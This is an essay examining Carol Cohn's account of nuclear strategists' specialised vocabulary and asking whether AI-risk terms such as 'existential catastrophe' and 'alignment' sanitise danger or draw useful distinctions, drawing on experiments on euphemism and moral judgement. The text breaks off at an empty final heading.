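# Technostrategic language and euphemism in the discussion of AI risk

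## What Carol Cohn heard among nuclear strategists

In 1987, after spending a year among nuclear strategists, the American scholar Carol Cohn gave the name "technostrategic language" to the specialised vocabulary in which they discuss their weapons. She concluded that this vocabulary obscured the people the weapons would kill and changed the thinking of anyone who learned to speak it, herself included. People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence have since developed their own vocabulary, including *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and the *pivotal act*, a single deliberate action that would prevent anyone from building a catastrophic AI. These terms may affect their speakers as Cohn thought the nuclear terms did, or they may draw distinctions that ordinary words would blur. Nobody appears to have published a full-length study applying her analysis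 to them. Any comparison has to begin with her full argument, which went well beyond the claim that strategists used euphemisms, or milder words for disturbing things.

### The workshop and the year that followed

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) is a chronological account of Carol Cohn's time among nuclear strategists. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategic doctrine and arms control. Her lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between government posts, universities and think tanks, nearly all of them men. They work out how to manage the arms race, deter the use of nuclear weapons and fight a nuclear war if deterrence fails. After the workshop, the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control offered her a place, and she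 stayed for a year as a participant observer, studying the group by joining in its life. She attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. In June 1987 she published a shorter version for a wider public, *Slick 'ems, Glick 'ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Cohn wanted to know how the strategists could think as they did. She couldn't explain it by wickedness, because she liked many of them and credited them with "charm, humor, intelligence, concern, and decency". As the year went on, she came to ask a less comfortable question, which was how she could think that way herself.

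Cohn coined the word "technostrategic" because she thought strategic thinking changed when technology changed, not when politics did, and because it relied on technological methods such as mathematical modelling, systems analysis, game theory and linear programming. Technostrategic language is the vocabulary strategists built from those methods, so its abstraction comes from the methods as well as the words.

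Cohn does not measure how often anyone used a given phrase, and she has no comparison group. Musgrave, in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, a set of teaching notes for a course on nuclear weapons, describes her article as a mixture of ethnography, autobiography and critique, and points out that it records one person's experience of a small, American part of the nuclear world. Cohn can establish only that people in this setting talked in these ways, and that one reflective newcomer noticed certain changes in herself.

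### Listening

Cohn divides the year into four stages. In the first she simply listened, and was struck by how bland the words were. "Clean bombs" are weapons that draw most of their energy from fusion rather than fission, so they release more of it as blast and less as radiation. Cohn remarks that the phrase implies radiation is the only dirty part of killing people. Analysts called incinerating cities "countervalue attacks". They called dead people "collateral damage", and one analyst told her wryly that the Air Force "doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories".

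Cohn also discusses the MX missile, which could carry ten warheads with a combined explosive power about 250 to 400 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The analysts scorned President Reagan's name for it, "the Peacekeeper", but they themselves called it a "damage limitation weapon". Cohn explains in a note that if the MX destroyed Soviet land-based missiles before launch, fewer would remain to strike the United States, which would limit the damage there. She still finds the term absurd, because Soviet bombers and submarines would survive. But "damage limitation" referred to a specific military effect, which "Peacekeeper" did not. Her method could not show whether such euphemisms change anyone's judgement.

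The "surgically clean strike" is the phrase easiest to test against numbers. It refers to a counterforce attack, which supposedly destroys the other side's weapons and command centres without significant injury to anything else. Cohn compares the phrase with three official American estimates of how many people such an attack would kill. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, projected 2 to 20 million deaths. A 1975 Defense Department study put the figure at 18.3 million. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, using different assumptions, estimated 50 million.

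The range of 2 to 20 million comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* and covers Americans who would die within thirty days of an attack on US missile silos. Cohn calls these deaths immediate, which is a little loose, since fallout and not blast would cause most of them. The range is wide because fallout is hard to predict. A ground-level explosion is the most likely to destroy a hardened silo, and it also throws up the most radioactive dirt. Seasonal winds alone can change the casualties by a factor of about three, and they also depend heavily on how many people reach shelter and how thick its walls are. For counterforce attacks in general, the Office thought a total below 8 to 10 million required quite optimistic assumptions.

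The figure of 18.3 million came out of a dispute over much lower estimates. In March 1974 James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a counterforce strike on the United States might kill "hundreds of thousands" of civilians. That September he gave a computed figure of about 800,000, which assumed a single one-megaton warhead for each silo and a population that had good shelters and used them. The physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel recount what followed in Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*. An expert panel that included Drell told the Senate that the casualty estimates were substantially too low and that nobody who seriously wanted to destroy American missiles would attack in the way the Department had imagined. The Department calculated again, and found that the less deadly of two attacks would also destroy fewer silos. Two 550-kiloton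 warheads on each of the 1,054 silos would kill 5.6 million people and destroy 42 per cent of the silos. Two three-megaton warheads on each would kill 18.3 million and destroy 80 per cent, which would still leave more than 200 missiles to fire back.

These calculations concern Americans under a Soviet attack, but the strategists' phrase usually described what American warheads would do to people in other countries. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that an American strike on Soviet silos would kill 3.7 to 13.5 million Soviet citizens, even with nine-tenths of the urban population in shelters.

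The objection to "surgically clean" is therefore stronger than a complaint about tone, because as a prediction the phrase was wrong by millions of lives. The critics showed this by arguing about megatonnage, height of burst and protection factors (measures of how much radiation a shelter keeps out). Their technical vocabulary was at least as forbidding as the one Cohn heard, and they used it to count the dead. Schlesinger's first figures were low because of the assumptions behind them, not because the language was abstract, and only people who understood the technical terms could challenge those assumptions.

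Cohn had expected to have to eavesdrop to find a sexual subtext, but lecturers used sexual imagery openly. One explained that the MX would go into the silos of the newest Minuteman missiles because those were "the nicest hole", and nobody would put his best missile in "a crummy hole". A military adviser to the National Security Council had written of releasing most of the American arsenal in "one orgasmic whump". A professor described India's first nuclear explosion as the country's loss of virginity. During a visit to a submarine, an officer grinned and asked the visitors whether they wanted to put their hands through a hole and "pat the missile".

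Cohn warns that individual motives cannot simply be inferred from the imagery, which comes from the wider culture and not from the particular men who repeat it. She asks what the imagery makes easier. Patting expresses possession, but people also pat babies and dogs, and a thing they can pat no longer seems lethal. A former Pentagon target analyst told her that nuclear war was "a pissing contest", meaning that plans to keep such a war limited were ridiculous because both sides would use everything they had. He was making a serious criticism of official doctrine, but his image made nuclear war sound like a prank.

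Domestic images surprised Cohn more than sexual ones. Missiles stood in "silos", and the crew of a Trident submarine called its missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm". A "bus" delivered the warheads, and the pattern in which they landed was a "footprint". The president's annual plan for producing new weapons was "the shopping list". Cohn thinks abstract terms alone would have created enough distance, so the domestic words must serve another purpose. She suggests that they tame the weapons, and that they fill the strategists' world with so much that is warm and human that the absence of actual humans goes unnoticed. Analysts also used the language of human death and survival for weapons. They called it "fratricide" when one warhead destroyed another from the same side, and by "survivability" they meant the survival of weapons.

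Related images present destruction as birth. Physicists at Los Alamos called the atomic bomb "Oppenheimer's baby", and before the first tests they said they hoped for a boy and not a girl, with "girl" meaning a dud. Edward Teller announced the successful test of the hydrogen bomb in 1952 with a telegram that read "It's a boy". Some of the language was religious. The first test was named Trinity, and strategists called their own community "the nuclear priesthood".

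This way of talking continued after the Cold War. At Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where Cohn's group had once strained to see the new B-1 bomber, hosts invited attendees of a deterrence conference to touch a row of nuclear-capable aircraft they called "the petting zoo". Van Son (2024), in *Dispatch from a nuclear petting zoo*, reports that a speaker at the same conference described submarine launch tubes deactivated under an arms control treaty as "neutered". He observes that the word presents a working launch tube as natural and arms control as an operation performed on it.

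### Learning to speak

In her second stage, Cohn began learning the language, starting with acronyms. She had thought of them as a convenience that also happened to shut outsiders out, but she found them enjoyable to use. Submarine-launched cruise missiles were "slick'ems" and ground-launched ones "glick'ems". The aircraft from which the president would supposedly direct a nuclear war was "Kneecap", after the initials of the National Emergency Airborne Command Post. Few people believed that the president would have time to board it, and they said the name with some derision. Cohn observed that the joke allowed them to keep working with the idea rather than drop it.

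Nearly everyone Cohn watched, including hawks and doves, lecturers and students, and men and women, enjoyed using such words. Part of the pleasure came from belonging to the few who knew, and part from a feeling of control. People who use the terms fluently begin to feel that they can control nuclear war, though nobody can control what happens once the missiles are launched. The more conversations Cohn took part in, the less nuclear war frightened her.

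Cohn explains the loss of fear partly by a change of viewpoint, which she illustrates by comparing two descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear attack. In a novel by Hisako Matsubara that draws on survivors' memories, black, hairless, faceless figures come screaming out of the dust. General Robert Rosenberg, a former member of the National Security Council staff, discusses how to maintain communications in a "nuclear environment" that would include "EMP blackout" (the failure of electronics under the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion) and "brute force damage to systems". Cohn argues that the passages differ in subject, not just in vividness. Matsubara describes the attack as a victim would see it, while Rosenberg writes as a user of nuclear weapons who must be able to launch the next one. Technostrategic language can express only the user's viewpoint, Cohn argues, so anyone who speaks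 it occupies the user's position for as long as the conversation lasts. The strategists knew perfectly well that they might not survive, but nothing in the way they talked required them to think about it.

"Only" is too strong if it covers all technical writing about nuclear war. Drell and von Hippel list the symptoms of radiation sickness, from the first nausea to the final infection, then ask the reader to multiply the description by millions. The Office of Technology Assessment describes families sitting in fallout shelters, not knowing whether they have already received a fatal dose. Both wrote about what the weapons would do to a population. Cohn was listening to people who compared forces and planned their use, and her claim is much harder to dispute for that kind of talk. How far a specialised vocabulary leaves out the victims seems to depend a good deal on what its speakers use it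 for.

### Dialogue

By the third stage Cohn knew enough to argue, and she resolved to do it in ordinary English. She wanted to see whether a well-informed person could hold a serious conversation that way. However complex her questions were, the men responded as though she were ignorant or simple-minded, and it seemed not to occur to them that she might be avoiding the jargon on purpose. She soon gave in and began to speak of "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", at which point long and interesting conversations opened up. (She came back to the penalties for saying the wrong thing in an essay of 1993 on gender.)

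When Cohn spoke the strategists' language, she could no longer say what she thought. The language did not include the word "peace". The nearest equivalent was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance in the numbers and types of weapons, not to the political and social conditions that people ordinarily mean by peace. Anyone who said "peace" marked herself as a soft-headed activist. Cohn thought it worse that her own concerns began to slip from her mind, and that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

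Cohn finally made sense of this when she read an article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer in the *New Republic* of January 1985. Krauthammer imagines a "regime A" in which the United States and the Soviet Union keep only their single-warhead missiles. Destroying one silo takes about two warheads, so an attacker uses up two missiles for every one he destroys. Krauthammer concludes, "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed."

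Invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles. If one side fires all of its missiles, it destroys 500 of the other's and has none left, while the other side still has 500. Now suppose each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece. The attacker can fire 20 missiles, hit each of the 100 enemy silos with two warheads, and still have 80 missiles when the other side has none. In the strategists' jargon, only the second arrangement provides an "incentive to strike first."

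Cohn then asks what has happened on the ground in regime A. Perhaps a thousand bombs, each ten to a hundred times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, have exploded in the victim's country, while the attacker's country is untouched. She explains that the attacker counts as worse off because he has fewer missiles. The *reference point* of a way of speaking is whatever its speakers count as gaining or losing, and here it is the weapons. "Collateral damage" is therefore an exact term as well as a mild one, because the deaths are collateral to the subject under discussion.

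In Krauthammer's defence, he was asking which arsenals would tempt a government to start a nuclear war, and a treaty on warheads that removes the temptation may save more lives than vivid prose. "Worse off" could even have a human meaning, since the victim's 500 surviving missiles could now destroy the aggressor's cities. But the passage Cohn quotes mentions no cities and compares only two stocks of missiles. Cohn also objects that governments go to war for political or military ends, so a theory that derives their incentive from the ratio of surviving warheads leaves out most of what would move them. If she is right, the wrong reference point leads to bad predictions as well as insensitive language.

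Cohn therefore thinks that experts using this language would accept a question about human beings as important but leave it to someone else, rather than call it wrong. She limits this criticism considerably by adding that the narrowness of the language of weapons would have mattered little if it had been one of several in use. It mattered because people who discussed security in any other language had almost no hope that anyone in authority would listen.

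### The terror, and what new words would not change

In her fourth stage, which she calls "the terror", Cohn found that she had started to think in the language. She would spend a day or two absorbed in a new military justification for a policy of "no first use" (a promise not to be the first side to use nuclear weapons in a war), then be aghast that she had been treating the moral reasons as insufficient. Or she would carefully weigh two rival arms control proposals before realizing that they shared assumptions she had never accepted, for instance that the arms race was something to manage rather than end. She had known this before she arrived and had forgotten it. One strategist advised newcomers to learn the technical terms first and decide later whether they were relevant. Cohn thinks this cannot work, because learning the terms changes the person who has to decide.

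Cohn considers whether strategists should use franker words, though she does not conclude that they should. In her example, instead of "In a counterforce attack against hard targets collateral damage could be limited", an analyst would have to say that the missiles aimed at the enemy's silos would cause the immediate mass murder of 10 million men, women and children, and the eventual death of many millions more. The revision makes clear who does what to whom, and how many die. The word "murder" also condemns the attack, so someone who thought the attack justified could accept the death toll but object to that word.

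Cohn grants that changing the words "might make some difference", but she doesn't think it would be enough. The main problem with the term "limited nuclear war" is the model it refers to, in which each side knows exactly which weapons have landed where and its communications survive. No field commander on the losing side uses the small nuclear weapons at his disposal, and nobody panics or faces an enraged public. Strategists judged the model by its internal logic, and a more vivid name would have left those assumptions in place. Similarly, replacing "collateral damage" with "mass murder" throughout the literature would make it more upsetting without changing the calculations. This is why Cohn says that the abstraction lies in the whole system of concepts.

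Cohn also believes that people who learn technostrategic language to gain influence are largely wrong to assume that officials use its reasoning to decide which weapons to build. She suspects that the language is "an ideological curtain" ("patina" in the *Bulletin*) over decisions that officials have made for quite different reasons. She offers this as a suggestion and documents no procurement decision to support it. The nearest thing to evidence is a note on interviews by Steven Kull, in which some strategists seemed to recognise that their models did not match the world but kept using them because unnamed "other people" believed in them.

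The suggestion is in tension with the rest of her argument. If the language mostly decorates decisions that have other causes, it can hardly be what leads governments to build the weapons, and reforming it would achieve little. The two claims are compatible if they concern different effects. A vocabulary might make it bearable for decent people to do a certain kind of work, and might make the results look reasonable to everybody else, without determining those results. That is probably the fairest reading of Cohn, who lists the role that such reasoning actually plays in strategists' thinking among the questions she had yet to answer. On this reading, her evidence about how the language feels to a speaker is not evidence about what governments do. Nor does she advise anyone to refuse to learn it. Nobody in power will listen to critics who refuse, but learning the language risks changing them,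 and she says she has no solution.

### Cohn's argument after four decades

*The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (Larkin, 2025) looks back on Cohn's essay from inside the profession it describes. Colleen Larkin, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, first read the essay in 2016 as an undergraduate at Wellesley, a women's college. She took it partly as a dare to master the language if that was the barrier to entry. Nearly a decade later, she reports much the same change in herself that Cohn had described. The jargon no longer disturbs her, and she has caught herself getting impatient with outsiders who recoil from it, though she says theirs is probably the most normal response.

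Larkin is gentler with the strategists than Cohn was. She writes that every field has its insider language, that the great majority of people who work on nuclear weapons want to make war less likely, and that some compartmentalisation is probably necessary for anyone who has to think about the subject all day. But she still finds that terms such as "limited" and "stability" can conceal more than they reveal, and that fluency in this language tends to keep debate on familiar lines. She also finds it ironic that scholars of nuclear politics love Cohn's essay and assign it to their students, while the leading journals in international relations publish little work of its kind.

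The most useful part of Larkin's reassessment is its list of open questions. The first two are central to Cohn's charge: exactly how technostrategic language distorts decisions and policy, and whether sanitised language might make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. The others are what happens when outsiders enter this world and have to start making decisions, how the language arose, and how countries with different strategic languages understand one another. Larkin still lists the first two as promising topics for research 38 years after Cohn's essay, which suggests that the essay has been influential because readers recognise what it describes, and much less because anyone has demonstrated an effect on policy.

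Musgrave explains Cohn's experience differently. He thinks people change because they want to belong to the group, and then start to talk as its members do. He expects that campaigners for the abolition of nuclear weapons would show something similar. Cohn's evidence cannot rule this out, because she learned the vocabulary while enjoying comfortable lodgings, a generous honorarium and lunches beside prominent political figures, and she says herself that the thrill did not come from the words alone. Larkin's career also combines learning the language with belonging to the group. Separating the two influences would require people who had learned the terms without joining the group, or who had joined it and kept to plain speech. Cohn tried the latter, but her attempt did not last long.

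### The danger that the AI vocabulary describes

Applying these questions to AI requires a few terms. A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An AI system is *misaligned* when its aims differ from those its makers or users intended. An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become, so the term also covers some futures in which people survive. Many AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies say that AI could cause human extinction. The central fear is that somebody will build a superintelligence that turns out to be misaligned, and that nobody will be able to stop it from killing everyone.

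## Does such language sanitize, or is it precise?

A more professional way to express the fear that a superintelligence will kill everyone is to say that a misaligned superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe. This wording is milder, but it is also broader, because it covers some futures in which people survive. A critic who calls "existential catastrophe" a euphemism and a defender who calls it a technical term may therefore both be right.

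### Four kinds of word, and how they overlap

Veterinarians say "depopulation" when they mean killing a whole herd or flock quickly, usually to stop a disease. The word is a *euphemism*, a milder term for something disturbing, and an outsider might think it means moving the animals elsewhere. It is also precise, because veterinarians distinguish depopulation from slaughter, which produces food, and from euthanasia, which ends an animal's suffering.

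A *dysphemism* is a harsher or more alarming word used in place of a neutral one. Officials who speak of "enhanced interrogation" may complain that their critics' word, "torture", is a dysphemism. "Torture" is certainly more alarming, but it is also more exact, because it has a formal definition and "enhanced interrogation" has no comparable one. The United Nations convention against torture defines it roughly as severe pain or suffering that officials deliberately inflict or permit for a purpose such as extracting information.

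*Jargon* is the vocabulary of a trade or group that outsiders find hard to follow, whether or not ordinary words could say the same thing. When soldiers say they "neutralised" a man, they mean they killed or disabled him, so the word is both jargon and a euphemism. A *technical term* is a word to which specialists have given a fixed meaning to draw a distinction that ordinary speech does not. "Myocardial infarction" is a technical term, though to many patients it is only jargon. It means the death of heart muscle that has lost its blood supply, whereas in a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping. People often call either one a "heart attack", but someone in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions within minutes, while most people having an infarction are awake and need a doctor to reopen an artery.

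A term can be exact and still soften what it describes, so showing that it is exact does not show that it is harmless.

### Words with a second, everyday meaning

Many AI terms have both an everyday and a technical meaning, and readers who know only the everyday meaning will assume it. "Hallucination" ordinarily means perceiving something that is not there. AI researchers use it for a language model's false or invented output, although the model perceives nothing. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) distinguishes ordinary polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, from *strategic polysemy*, where speakers benefit from having both meanings available. The paper coins *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the option of denying that meaning later. For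 example, a company can tell customers that its "agent" pursues goals on their behalf. If a critic then asks who is responsible when the agent does harm, the company can answer that an agent is only a program that calls a model in a loop.

A speaker can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. LaCroix and colleagues consider it enough that the misreading is foreseeable and that institutions reward it.

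Their main complaint is that some words make software sound like a person, which they think encourages exaggerated hopes and fears, including fears of superintelligence. This is the opposite of Cohn's complaint, which was about words that made terrible things sound ordinary. But one of their examples fits her complaint too. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between a machine and human values, while in practice developers measure it by narrow proxies, such as a model of which answers people prefer. A developer who announces progress on alignment can therefore reassure the public about ethics while promising only a better score on those proxies.

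LaCroix and colleagues use terms, definitions and headlines to show that the words could mislead people. They did not measure any reader's beliefs, so their evidence does not show how many people the words have misled.

The paper ends with a table that translates suspect terms into literal descriptions. "Scheming" becomes goal-conditioned text that a model produces under certain prompts or incentives. For "alignment", the table lists "software bug or design defect" as a description that might be simpler. The idea goes back in AI to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who gave their procedures names such as UNDERSTAND. He suggested a meaningless label like G0034, so that a programmer would have to convince people by some other means that the program understood anything.

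Some of the translations have the same problem they are meant to solve. "Goal-conditioned" is jargon to most readers. "Text" accurately names what a language model produces, but LaCroix and colleagues describe an agent as a model with memory and tools. If such a system issues a command that deletes a hospital's records, "text" is a euphemism for what it has done. Even an accurate description of a mechanism can leave out the people it harms, as military abstractions do.

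### The plain restatement

The remedy is to describe effects in a *plain restatement*, which makes the same claim but specifies who does what to whom, and how many die. Cohn's rewriting of "collateral damage" was one example. George Orwell did the reverse in "Politics and the English Language" (1946). He put the Ecclesiastes verse "the race is not to the swift, nor the battle to the strong" into modern official prose, where the race and the battle became "success or failure in competitive activities".

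In plain language, "A misaligned superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe" might become "A company could build an AI system far more capable than any person, the system could pursue aims that nobody at the company intended, and it could kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive or leave survivors in a world that never recovers." The plain version is useful because it separates two outcomes that "existential catastrophe" covers. Someone who uses the technical term need not choose between them, and a listener may assume that the speaker meant only one.

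The check can also support the specialist term. If the plain version drops a difference that somebody would act on, as "heart attack" does, specialists have a good reason to keep their own word.

Restating a term in plain words doesn't show why a speaker preferred it, or whether listeners would feel or act differently if they heard the plain version. Only evidence about people can answer those questions. A false prediction is still false in plain words, and the rewriter can still slip in a judgment, as Cohn did with "murder". Where nobody knows how many people would die, the rewriter should say so, because an invented number would be more misleading than the vague term.

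### The case that the language sanitises

Orwell's essay contains the classic case against soft political language. Aircraft bomb defenceless villages, soldiers drive out the inhabitants and machine-gun the cattle, and officials call it "pacification". Orwell thought that politicians need such words because they want to name things without calling up pictures of them. He was concerned about speakers as well as the public, because he believed that ready-made phrases do part of a person's thinking for him. Combined with Cohn's observations, his argument has three premises:

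1. The specialised vocabulary leaves out the deaths.
2. People who discuss a danger without mentioning the deaths feel its gravity less.
3. People who feel the gravity less make worse decisions about the danger.

Critics who say this vocabulary sanitizes claim that it leaves out the deaths, that this affects how people feel, and that their decisions get worse as a result. Anyone can check the first claim by restating each term in plain words. The other two are psychological, and neither Orwell nor Cohn tested them experimentally.

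### The case that it is precise

Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, gave the best-known defence of unemotional discussion of nuclear war. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table of "tragic but distinguishable" postwar states, which range from 2 million American dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Someone who says only that nuclear war would be the end of everything cannot express the difference between these outcomes, and has no reason to support a shelter programme that might lead to a better one.

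In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), Kahn compared the subject with the trade in girls for Victorian brothels, which he said had lasted as long as it did partly because people could not discuss it openly. To critics who disliked the "icy rationality" of strategic research institutes, he was tempted to reply by asking whether they would prefer "a warm, human error". His defence also has three premises:

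1. Different catastrophes need different responses.
2. Ordinary words blur the differences between them.
3. People who are calm reason better about which response to choose.

If these claims are true, the vocabulary improves decisions. The heart attack example shows that the first two can both be true, at least in medicine. Whether they are true for AI depends on the term. "Calm" is separate, since a panicking doctor could still use "myocardial infarction" correctly.

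Kahn's table presents the deaths openly, with the dead in one column and the years of recovery in the other. James Newman, who reviewed the book for *Scientific American* in 1961, still called it "a moral tract on mass murder". He seems to have objected to the act of calmly comparing tens of millions of deaths with twice as many, and franker words would not have answered that objection.

The arguments are largely compatible. A vocabulary can leave out the dead and still draw distinctions that save lives, and a speaker can correct the omission by giving the number of deaths next to the term. Both arguments also assume that specialised language makes people feel less, so an experiment showing that milder words weaken people's feelings supports Orwell and Kahn equally. Deciding between them would require finding out whether people make better or worse choices when they feel less.

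### Gusterson's rival explanation

The strategists' calm may have another source. In the late 1980s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork among nuclear weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he described people who acknowledged to themselves what their work was for. Most had a considered belief that nuclear weapons prevent war and that nobody would ever use the ones they designed. The laboratory's routines strengthened that belief. Secrecy bound colleagues together, and designers who worked towards a nuclear test and saw it succeed came away feeling that people could control these weapons. Gusterson also studied the anti-nuclear activists who protested against the laboratory, and he treated their fear, too, as something people learned in a community.

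On this account, the words matter much less. A weapons designer could accept the plain statement that this warhead would kill a million people, and answer that this is why no government will fire it. Replacing the jargon would leave him as calm as before. Musgrave similarly suggests that people change because they want to belong to a group, though Gusterson gives more weight to what the group believes.

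Cohn's own experience is some evidence that Gusterson's account shouldn't replace hers. She never accepted the assumptions behind the strategists' arguments, but her fear still faded as she became absorbed in them. However, she was a visitor for a year, and Gusterson was describing people who had made a career of the work. Language could account for much of what happens to a newcomer, even though conviction keeps established designers in the job.

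### What softer wording does to readers

Psychologists have tested the claim about feeling mainly by giving people two descriptions of the same act. Walker, Turpin and colleagues published four such studies in *Cognition* in 2021 and summarised them in *Controlling the narrative* (2022). The studies had 1,906 participants living in the United States, according to *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021). Participants read statements about fictional people, for example that Emily worked at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse". They judged actions more favourably when the statement used the more agreeable term. They also thought both versions were largely true, and considered people who used the agreeable term much more moral and trustworthy than liars.

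A milder word can lower a reader's disapproval by suggesting a milder act or by describing the same act in a pleasanter tone. Walker and colleagues' fourth study partly separates these effects, because the researchers gave some participants factual details of what had happened. The wording still influenced those participants, but less. So some of the effect comes from readers using the word to guess at missing facts, and some remains when they have less to guess. Walker (2023) reaches the same conclusion in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, a doctoral thesis covering eight experiments and 4,828 participants.

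A newer experiment gives an estimate of how much euphemism softens judgment. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) had 38 people read 120 short scenes in Russian while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The scenes covered 40 situations, each written with a direct word, a euphemism and a harmless word. In one situation, a doctor asks a blood donor about his HIV status, and the donor decides to lie about it, conceal it or talk about it. Participants rated the severity of each act from 0 to 5. The average was 4.09 for direct words, 3.61 for euphemisms and 0.74 for harmless acts. Euphemism therefore lowered the rating by 0.48 points, about a seventh of the gap between a plainly described offence and a harmless act, and readers still thought the euphemised acts were serious.

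Even that figure may be too high as a measure of tone alone. A donor who conceals his status might have refused to answer, which would warn the doctor, while a donor who lies has given her false information. Readers who judge the two differently may be responding sensibly to different facts. The same problem affects "collateral damage" for "wounded civilian", which Gorodnicheva and colleagues give as an example of a euphemism that keeps its factual content. The military phrase also covers dead civilians and ruined buildings. The difference in ratings remained after the researchers controlled statistically for the words' length, frequency and emotional character, but those controls cannot establish that two words describe the same act.

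The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Direct words produced a larger electrical response than euphemisms between roughly 440 and 670 milliseconds after the word appeared. Gorodnicheva and colleagues read this as evidence that readers reconsider the moral meaning of an act more when its name is blunt. They found no reliable difference in the earlier response that researchers associate with words that don't fit their context. However, harmless words also produced a larger late response than euphemisms, which is hard to explain if that response reflects moral evaluation. The researchers suggest that harmless acts stood out because most of the scenes described offences. If so, the response does not simply track how bad an act seems. They also did not preregister their analysis.

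Larger samples support the behavioural finding. In *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, Stanley and Neck (2024) ran several experiments on bribery and fraud with a total of 3,081 participants. Euphemistic labels made the offences seem less severe. According to Gorodnicheva and colleagues, the effect persisted even after participants had read accurate descriptions of the wrongdoing. *Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool*, an experiment on six scenarios of corporate conduct, found that euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable and also made ethical practices look better.

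That result also shows that these experiments tested a different kind of language from the vocabulary of AI risk. The researchers chose words that readers find agreeable, often comparing them with disagreeable ones. "Existential catastrophe" is dry but hardly agreeable. None of these studies compared a technical abstraction with a statement of how many people would die, which is the comparison needed to test Cohn's argument.

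### The body's response, and the effect of jargon

Euphemisms also weaken the body's reaction to words. In *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011) asked 24 volunteers to read words aloud while a device measured the electrical resistance of their skin, which changes with emotional arousal. The words were two strong English swear words, two neutral words, and a substitute for each made from its first letter, such as "the F-word". The researchers told everyone exactly what each substitute stood for, so the substitutes could not lie about or conceal a stronger meaning. The swear words produced a larger reaction than their substitutes, by roughly half a standard deviation (t = 2.25). Replacing the neutral words made no reliable difference.

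Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce think that people learn to associate unpleasant feelings with the sound of a word, so that a substitute can carry the meaning without setting off the feeling. They conclude that people may avoid a whole subject if a word is painful to say, and that a euphemism can let them think about it. That would support the precision defence, but the experiment does not test it, since the researchers measured skin responses and not whether anyone thought longer or better. The experiment also used swear words, which are an unusual case. A word like "extinction" has no taboo sound, and any distress it causes probably comes from its meaning.

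Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2020) gave about 650 adults short passages on self-driving cars, surgical robots and three-dimensional bioprinting, with or without jargon. People who read the jargon found the passages harder to process, reported less interest in science and felt less like the sort of people who understand it. Defining the terms did not solve the problem. If the jargon of AI risk has the same effect, it may put newcomers off more than it calms them. That fits Cohn's complaint that people who discussed weapons without the experts' vocabulary had almost no hope of being heard. Losing these people would harm decisions by narrowing the group that makes them.

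### From weaker feelings to worse decisions

People who judge an act less harshly do not necessarily make a worse decision about it. Stanley and Neck come closest to connecting judgements with decisions, because participants who read euphemisms were also less motivated to punish the offenders. The right punishment for a bribe cannot depend on which synonym a report uses, so if wording alone changes the punishment, at least one group of participants must be wrong. The experiment cannot show which group, and harsh words might make people too severe as easily as euphemisms make them too lenient.

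The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of *moral disengagement* describes eight ways in which people do harm without condemning themselves, including euphemistic labelling. He cited a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues in which adults attacked another person more aggressively when the experimenters presented the attack as a game than when they called it aggression. This is more relevant to Cohn's strategists than a rating of Emily's job, because it measured what people did. But a game also has rules that permit the attack, so participants may have responded to the permission as well as to the softer name.

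Circumstances can also influence how readily people accept a euphemism. In *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying*, participants' scores for euphemistic labelling were slightly higher when an audience was laughing than when the victim was mean, by 0.19 standard deviations. The difference was much larger for moral justification, the claim that a harmful act serves a good end, which scored 0.74 standard deviations higher when the victim was mean than when the victim was likeable. These results concern bullying rather than catastrophe, but they suggest caution about treating euphemism as the main way people come to accept harm. Gusterson's weapons designers also relied on a justification, the belief that their work prevented war.

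Euphemism may affect speakers more than readers. Niemi, Chakroff and Young (2017), in *Talking in Euphemisms Can Chip Away at Your Sense of Morality*, write that people find it easier to behave unethically when they perceive their own actions in indirect terms. Indirect speech can protect speakers from other people's blame and help convince them that the act was not so bad. They do not think this process is conscious. Theirs is the psychological claim here closest to what Cohn reported about herself. But it concerns acts that the speaker has reason to excuse, and someone who warns about extinction has less obvious reason to feel guilty than someone planning a missile strike.

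The claim that calm improves reasoning has even less direct support. The best evidence for it comes from a study of lawyers, which is also the best available evidence on whether experts respond to wording the way other people do.

### Do experts respond in the same way?

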